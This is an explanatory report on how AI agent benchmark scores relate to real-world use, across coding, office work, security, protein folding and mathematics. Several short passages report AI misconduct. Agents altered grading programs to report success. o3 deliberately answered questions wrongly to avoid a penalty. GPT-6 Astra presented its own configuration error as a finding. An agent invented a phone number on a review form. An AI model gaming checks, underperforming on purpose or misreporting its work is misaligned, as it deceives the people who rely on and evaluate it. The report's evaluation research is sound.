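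More capable agents find more elaborate shortcuts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents looked up solutions in online blogs, copied a repair from a later version of the code, or altered the grading program to report success. OSWorld 2.0's designers searched for such loopholes before releasing the benchmark. In one example they give, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a grader that checks only the places along the way would accept driving directions.

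### Simulated users

Hiring people to play the customer in thousands of test conversations with customer-service agents is expensive, so many organisers use a second language model instead. Caban reports that Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from the benchmark τ-bench.

The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A difference that large could easily reverse the ranking of two agents whose developers used different models for the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions.

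Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so no single adjustment to the scores would correct both errors. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that a test with only one type of simulated customer would miss.

### Which jobs the tasks come from

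Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks are heavily concentrated in computing. They also measured the share of fields of work that each benchmark covers, counting a field as covered even if only one task belongs to it. SWE-bench covers 13% of fields, OSWorld covers 30%, and all 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%.

A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more fields. WebShop, a shopping benchmark, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of fields, while GDPval has 220 tasks, drawn from professionals in many occupations, and covers 47.8%.

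The imbalance is even greater for skills. Most benchmark tasks use two skills, getting information and working with computers. The researchers estimate that these make up less than 5% of US employment, weighting each skill by its importance in every job. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but is largely absent from the benchmarks. A language model assigned the tasks to fields and skills, but people who checked a sample agreed with it about 90% of the time.

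### Do rankings carry over?

Patel and colleagues propose judging agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between how agents rank on one set of tasks and how they rank on another. They suggest three checks of increasing difficulty. An evaluator could hold back some tasks at random, rank agents on one kind of equipment and test them on another, or reword the requests without changing their meaning.

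In a 2025 contest, 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked the teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones. In the part of the contest about carrying out plans, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

This figure covers only 13 teams, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. A moderate positive correlation would fit the data, so the public ranking may still have been informative. The data do count against a near-perfect correlation, and Patel and colleagues had set 0.85 as the threshold for dropping their concern. In the planning part, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was fairly informative there, but average scores were still 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks.

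Teams' planning scores also did not reliably predict their execution scores. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between teams' best scores in these two parts of the contest, which could be due to chance.

A correlation describes a whole ranking and cannot say which agent should come first. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a score for each agent:

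score = α × average result − β × instability of its rank − γ × spread of its results

The formula is untested, and its weights α, β and γ have not been set. Even a successful test would show only that one set of benchmark tasks predicts another, because none of the three checks includes an outcome outside the benchmarks, such as performance at work.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how far to trust rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) estimated results on eight benchmarks from a subset of each one's tasks, and found that the subsets reproduced rankings better than absolute scores. But Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and databases, and concluded that standard benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly. Roig, who works for a company that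 sells AI to businesses, tested mostly open models from before late 2025, so this may not hold for the leading models. The two findings are compatible if rankings carry over between similar tasks but become less reliable as the tasks become less alike.

As with ImageNet, a reliable ranking is enough to choose between two systems, but a forecaster predicting when useful agents will arrive also needs reliable absolute scores.

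### When scores are too low

A benchmark can also make an agent look less capable than it is. In the first SWE-bench results, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when simple search software chose which files it saw. It resolved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmer had edited, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the irrelevant code. The model was the same each time, so its score tripled because its input changed. Real users would not know in advance which files to supply, but better search tools could find many of them.

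Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect in OSWorld. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received a text description of the screen. Kirgis and colleagues report that giving an agent a missing tool often improves its performance by more than 10%.

An agent's score also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. In cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising as evaluators increased the amount of text an agent could read and write, with each tenfold increase bringing a similar gain. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 finished 33.0% of tasks at medium effort and 44.3% at maximum. Of the two settings in between, the lower-effort one scored 36.9% and the higher-effort one 33.3%, so small differences on only 108 tasks are probably noise.

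Scores can also understate what a model can do. A grading bug in HCAST, a collection that supplies many of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graders may count a refusal as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

Pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out of websites, also hold down scores on web tasks, even when agents improve in other ways. The *OSWorld* website has instructions for routing traffic so that sites are less likely to identify the agent as a bot, which would lower its score. Whether failing at a CAPTCHA should count against an agent depends on its intended use, because it will meet CAPTCHAs when booking hotels on the open web but not when working inside a company's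 own systems.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read the logs of what agents did, because a pass or fail does not show whether the agent, its tools or the grader was responsible. When they read the logs for the airline tasks in τ-bench, the benchmark that an idle agent could often pass, they found errors and ambiguities in the tasks themselves. Capable agents had failed because of these flaws, so the scores had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed five times out of five.

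## AI agents at work compared with their scores

Programmers began using coding agents widely about a year after models first scored well on SWE-bench. How much time the agents save is less clear. In other office work, the best models still produce results that an employer would send back.

### From SWE-bench to everyday coding

For coding agents, regular professional use is a better endpoint than first service, because a programmer usually checks the agent's work before anyone relies on it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and half of them regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Respondents had used coding agents for seven months on average, so a typical user started in about August 2025. In February, an update by METR (2026) on its productivity research put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits, which are saved changes to programs,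 at about 4%.

| Period | Best scores | Use at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.96% on SWE-bench | – |
| Early 2025 | 40–52% on SWE-bench Verified | Experienced developers work more slowly with AI in a trial |
| Mid-2025 | 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified | The typical survey respondent starts using agents |
| Early 2026 | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Half the respondents regularly use Claude Code |
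| Later in 2026 | About 95% on SWE-bench Verified | Single engineers direct rewrites of very large programs |

The delay was about a year if measured from when models could resolve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified, and under three years if measured from the first SWE-bench results. Both are far shorter than the nearly 13 years between the Urban Challenge and public robotaxis.

The survey probably overstates adoption. METR recruited partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. The commit figure probably understates adoption, because it covers only one of several competing agents.

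### Do coding agents save time?

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

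Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet they thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. They knew their code unusually well, so they needed less help than someone new to a project would.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

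METR believes the true savings were larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

An outside analysis of the same data partly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average speedup, but nobody can tell by how much.

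To avoid this problem, METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful for that task, but it does not measure the gain over working without AI, because everyone had an AI model.

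People's own estimates are much higher than the trial results. The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

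Coding is also only part of a programmer's job. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and an agent makes it three times as fast, the whole project takes 20% less time. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result, takes as long as before. Review may take longer if there is more code to read.

Observational data suggest that AI use increases output, with some side effects. Epoch AI estimated the engineering effort behind the daily output of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of output rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, and people who build a coding agent are likely to be unusually good at using one. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated in October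 2026, cites research by DORA, a Google programme that studies software teams. DORA linked AI use to less stable software but also to faster delivery, which fits poorly with the article's title.

The largest claimed effect is at Anthropic, which METR studied for 11 weeks in 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pace is also measured largely with benchmarks, so a doubling does not show that the models became useful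 for other work twice as fast.

### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench counts a repair as successful if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read and maintain the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs. The repairs covered 95 tasks and came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

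Reviewers can be inconsistent, so they also judged 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by the human one:

adjusted approval rate = share of the model's repairs approved / 0.68

A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, and their unadjusted rates were 35 points below. These gaps imply that maintainers would have approved about 23% of all attempts, or a third after the adjustment, while nearly 60% passed the tests.

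Some of the rejected code had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a second attempt might fix. Other repairs passed every test but broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had one attempt, while the accepted human repairs had already been through the usual process of feedback and revision. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the 68% too high and the agents look worse. On the other hand, METR helped the agents by telling maintainers not to require new tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor.

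METR also showed maintainers some repairs that had failed the tests, to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. It found a wrongly rejected repair in only one of 27 tasks, a much smaller share than OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks would suggest. For the models METR studied, SWE-bench therefore overstated how much of their code was ready to use.

Newer models may do better, but they still have trouble with strict standards. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, requires agents to solve difficult problems with code that meets production standards. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic figures reported in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Fable 5 scores about 95% on SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so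 stricter standards explain only part of the difference.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

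The best agent had a success rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* listed 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder had reported 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes across all 240 projects.

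Better models explain only part of the rise. The testers also gave each agent a second AI agent to criticise its work, and allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models. If Fable 5 used the full $150 on every project, the cost per acceptable project would be about $950, well above the $600 that clients had paid on average. Most projects finished below the limit, so the actual cost was less than $950, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

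AI models could not yet replace humans in judging this work. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human ratings of older models, then tried it on newer ones. The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human raters. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

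The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took professionals longer, so METR's time horizon does not apply to these projects.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, also relies on expert reviewers in its original form. But its results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version that uses an AI model as the grader. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. This average difference is small, but the freelance judge's problems appeared only when it graded newer models.

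Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models, and built a 206-task benchmark around fields they expect to benefit most, such as chip design and finance. Their approach is better for predicting where expensive models will first be worth their price, while GDPval's is better for predicting wide use, which also depends on ordinary work.

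Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and that every result would still have needed revision.

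In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who missed the mistake could have published a false result, so employees would need to check the agent's work carefully even when it looked finished.

Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that work. Dropping tasks that agents can do lowers the average score, so the 65% slightly understates what the models can do at Epoch, and a failure on every remaining task is less surprising. Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six reached the employee standard.

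These results help explain why scores can rise for a long time with little change in who does the work. An agent that meets 65% of a task's requirements may save an employee some effort, but the employer still needs the employee. Once the agent meets them all, the employer can give the task to the agent, as Epoch AI did with its charts.

AI use in freelance work is growing, mostly with people still involved. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

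### An agent publishes an app

An open-world evaluation gives an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and researchers then study closely what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish such an evaluation from a benchmark: it takes place in a live setting, the work would take a person days or weeks, there are very few tasks, people may help the agent with incidental obstacles, and researchers judge the agent mainly from its logs. An evaluation need not have all five.

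An agent was told to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the program was the easy part. The agent also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review.

The agent succeeded, and the app became available to the public in the App Store. A person had to make one avoidable intervention because the agent had forgotten where it had stored some login details. The logs showed that it had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed both problems.

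The attempt cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost only $25, and the agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to work without being asked. A simple program could have checked the status for almost nothing, so the cost was due more to a clumsy method than to the difficulty of the task.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and present such tests as early warnings of what agents may soon do widely. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because app stores may soon receive large numbers of automated submissions.

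Evaluations of AI agents have included large projects, such as an agent-written C compiler that cost about $20,000. Across the evaluations surveyed, agents stayed on track for a long time in well-organised coding tasks but had trouble operating programs from what appeared on screen. Whether a run succeeded often depended on human help.

### Selected failures and selected successes

Mondal and Bhardwaj examine 28 cases of disappointing deployment that others had already documented in education, health care, software and law. They sort the failures into three types. Some systems did well on a convenient measure that missed what mattered, such as coding assistants whose programs passed tests but contained security holes. Others helped at the time without lasting benefit, such as chatbots that helped students finish exercises but not learn the material. In the third type, a good average hid poor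 results for some groups.

All the cases they sort this way are failures. Without a matching set of successes, the collection cannot show whether a high score makes failure less likely, or how long a successful deployment takes. Several cases also involve older software that predicts a risk, such as the hospital sepsis model, so they provide little evidence about agents.

The best-known successes of 2026 have the opposite bias, since people publicised them because they worked. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

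That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. No engineer could have read the code properly at that speed, so the project had to depend on automatic checks.

A translation is easy to check because a working original already exists. Engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, and they can reuse old tests that check only the program's behavior. The new language, Rust, adds another check because its compiler rejects many common memory errors. When a check fails, the agent can easily try again.

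The original program also settles most questions about what the translation should do. In METR's review, by contrast, agents had to guess what maintainers would like, and Epoch AI's designers wanted a graphic that suited the organisation's style. But a translation could change some behaviour unnoticed if nobody had written a test for it or compared how the two versions handled it.

GitHub's project was larger and took longer. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

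These rewrites are strong evidence that agents can do large, real projects, even though their average scores on freelance and office work might make a reader doubt it. They are weaker evidence of how much value agents add. If a company would never have spent two years of a team's time on a rewrite, its gain from doing it with AI is whatever the new version does better than the old one, not two years of saved work.

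### Agents that browse and buy

Personal agents became available to the public soon after scores on computer-use tests rose. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September 2026, a month after the best OSWorld score reached 90%. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, sometimes without being asked each time. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

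Meta's competing agent, Muse, spread even faster. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts shows interest in Muse but doesn't measure how often people trust it with a purchase.

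By the definition of first service, personal agents have gone further than most coding agents because they can act while nobody is watching. The delay from OSWorld's first results in 2024 was a little over two years. Neither company had to build a fleet or map a city, and Meta could offer its agent to existing users of its other products.

Personal agents face more difficult interactions than a coding agent working in its own copy of a program. Shops change prices and run out of stock, websites try to block automated visitors, and people reply to emails in unexpected ways, sometimes perhaps to mislead the agent. Much of this happens on a screen, where Kapoor and colleagues report that agents can handle tasks only a tenth to a hundredth as long as in text.

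Mistakes on errands are also harder to reverse than mistakes in code. A programmer can discard a bad change before it reaches anyone, but a user can't take back an email once someone has read it, and returning a purchase takes time even when the shop allows it. Suppose a successful errand saves the user $5 of time and a wrong purchase costs $50 in money and trouble. By the break-even rule, the agent must succeed about 91% of the time to be worth using. If a coding agent's success is worth $20 and discarding a failure costs $2, it needs to succeed only about 9% of the time.

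If the agent asked the user to confirm each payment, mistakes would do less damage, but the user would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The user could also correct only what the confirmation shows, so they could easily spot a wrong price but not an invented phone number on a form.

Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with updated software, finishes tasks on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. This speed makes an agent more convenient but does not by itself make it more reliable.

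## Protein folding, software flaws, film ratings and mathematics

Photo search reached the public about seven months after a contest, and driverless taxis took nearly 13 years. The delay also varied widely after contests in biology, computer security, film recommendation and mathematics.

### Protein structures nobody had published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests software that predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The organisers collect shapes that laboratories have recently measured but not yet made public. Teams receive only the amino-acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the laboratory results.

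One of CASP's main measures, GDT_TS, comes from laying the predicted structure over the real one. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their correct position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on, then:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 80% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 96% within 4 and all within 8 would score 91.5.

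In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. It got 244.0 points in the assessors' overall ranking, which adds up how far each group beat the average, while the next best group got 90.8. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi compared the jump to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracies in 2012. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) concluded that the results solved the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins.

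The score was a good guide to real use mainly because of how CASP chose its test cases. Every round uses new proteins, so nobody could have trained on the answers, whereas models may have done so with SWE-bench. This means every round includes the kind of check that Recht's team made on ImageNet with new photographs. Biologists had also chosen to study these proteins for their own reasons, so the test cases resembled the proteins that other biologists would want to look up.

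The resemblance was not perfect, because the contest can include only proteins whose structures a laboratory has measured. The score is therefore weaker evidence about proteins that are hard to measure, including those with no fixed shape.

DeepMind had also entered a category that allows people to help the software. Before predicting structures in bulk, it had to improve AlphaFold until the software did equally well without help. In July 2021, about a year after the contest, DeepMind released the code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of predicted structures that covered nearly every human protein.

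Biologists could use a prediction almost exactly as the contest software produced it. They needed no new equipment or permission, and they could treat the structure as a hypothesis and test the parts that mattered to them. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so users have some idea where to be careful. The delay would be much longer if the goal were a new medicine, because a drug developer with the right structure must still find a molecule that works and test it on patients.

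### From seven system calls to real software

DARPA, which ran the vehicle races, held its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that seven teams competed for nearly $4 million and that the winner came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh team.

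For the contest, DARPA built a simplified operating system with seven system calls, which are the requests a program makes to its operating system, for example to open a file. Linux has more than 300. Nearly all the contestants analyzed programs by simulating them, so their tools needed a model of what each call does. Having only seven calls spared the teams a great deal of tedious work that any tool for ordinary software would require.

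The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real programs written in C and Java, but Axios described the final as a "manufactured environment" in which the organisers had inserted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 inserted flaws, of which the finalists found 54 and repaired 43, in an average of 45 minutes. The counts combine the results of all seven teams, so a buyer of any one system should expect lower counts.

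The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, up from one in the semifinal. Like CASP's proteins, these were new and naturally occurring, so they are better evidence that the tools would work elsewhere than the planted flaws are. They do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many such flaws the teams missed. The teams repaired 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. They spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, which is about $20,000 for each of the 18 flaws even if none of the spending is counted toward the planted ones.

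DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that the systems would be available as open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that general AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Real use followed within a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts of the flaws publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, 97,664 and 100,222, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searches. The industry body FIRST had forecast 66,000 for the whole year, and the count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (2026).

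Real use therefore came about ten years after the 2016 contest and months after the 2025 one. The simplified operating system used in 2016 explains part of the difference. The 2016 teams also had no large language models, so a more realistic contest that year would probably have produced worse results and would not have led to earlier use.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

People can now find flaws much faster than they can check and repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models, and it keeps a public ledger of some of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger as of 2 November. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 flaws remained:

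| Status | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only 4% of the flaws were marked fixed, but this figure is probably too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that Anthropic's own dashboard counted 629 flaws that maintainers had published a repair for, whether or not they had answered the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

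Human checking is a large part of the problem. By October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible software flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them.

Estimates of how much of that work is wasted differ by source. Outside security firms accepted 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total, and duplicates counted as valid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. His count covers only one project, but it is closer to what a maintainer needs to know. The 2025 contest measured how fast software could write a repair but did not measure how long a volunteer would need to decide whether to trust it.

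Attackers can use the same abilities. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck reports that a steady 1.4% of all recorded flaws are exploited, which would be about 1,400 in 2026, so the two organisations must be counting different things. Because the total has doubled, a steady share still means about twice as many exploited flaws.

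### A million dollars for a tenth of a star

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The measure was the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. Netflix's software had an error of about 0.95 stars on a one-to-five scale, so winning the prize required reducing the error by roughly a tenth of a star.

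The contest's design kept teams from winning by tuning their software to the public leaderboard. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that the leaderboard showed each team's error on one set of ratings, while a separate set, whose results only Netflix could see, decided the prize. Teams improved on Netflix's software by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, but nobody reached 10% until 2009.

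Netflix never put the full winning system, which blended hundreds of separate models, into service. It had tested some of the new methods and explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort needed" (quoted in FlowingData, 2012).

Netflix did use methods from an earlier entry that had reduced the error by 8.43%, although MathWorks notes that it first had to overcome their limitations. The contest supplied a fixed set of 100 million ratings, while the live service had over five billion and gained four million a day, enough to match the contest's total every 25 days. Netflix got about 84% of the improvement it had asked for from a much simpler system, and the rest was not worth the effort.

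The contest measured how well systems predicted ratings, as intended, but that ability was also becoming less valuable to Netflix. When Netflix sent out DVDs, a star rating was its main evidence that a customer had watched the film. By 2012 it was streaming films and could directly record what people watched. A system could predict ratings very accurately and still be poor at finding something a customer would watch that evening.

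Other companies benefited too. The technology chief of an internet radio company told IEEE Spectrum that the company had built some of the contestants' ideas into its own system (*Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*). The prize was therefore a reasonable guide to which methods would be useful, but not to whether anyone would use the winning entry.

### What the olympiad medals implied

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher. The olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired its own judges.

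Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were weak evidence of any new ability. On a difficulty scale devised by the US team's coach, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. An earlier DeepMind model had solved a problem rated 30. The contest had no problems rated between 30 and 50, so the new models' limit could have been almost anywhere in that range. The medals did show good reliability, since each model had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

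Experts disagreed about what this meant for mathematical research. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University who was also working with DeepMind, told the South China Morning Post that AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), dismissed a forecast of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year as "pure fantasy". They pointed out that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996.

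Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by Willison (2025), asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was clearly on the horizon. He answered, "Obviously not." Litt noted that students spend about an hour and a half on each olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years, but he allowed that the remaining obstacles might fall soon.

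AI was already contributing to research in a small way before the olympiad. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Much larger results followed the medals, as Fortune (2026), Scientific American and the Lean programming community reported.

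| Date in 2026 | Result | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A short calculation |
| September | OpenAI's model proves that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Computer proof checker |
| November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Computer proof checkers |

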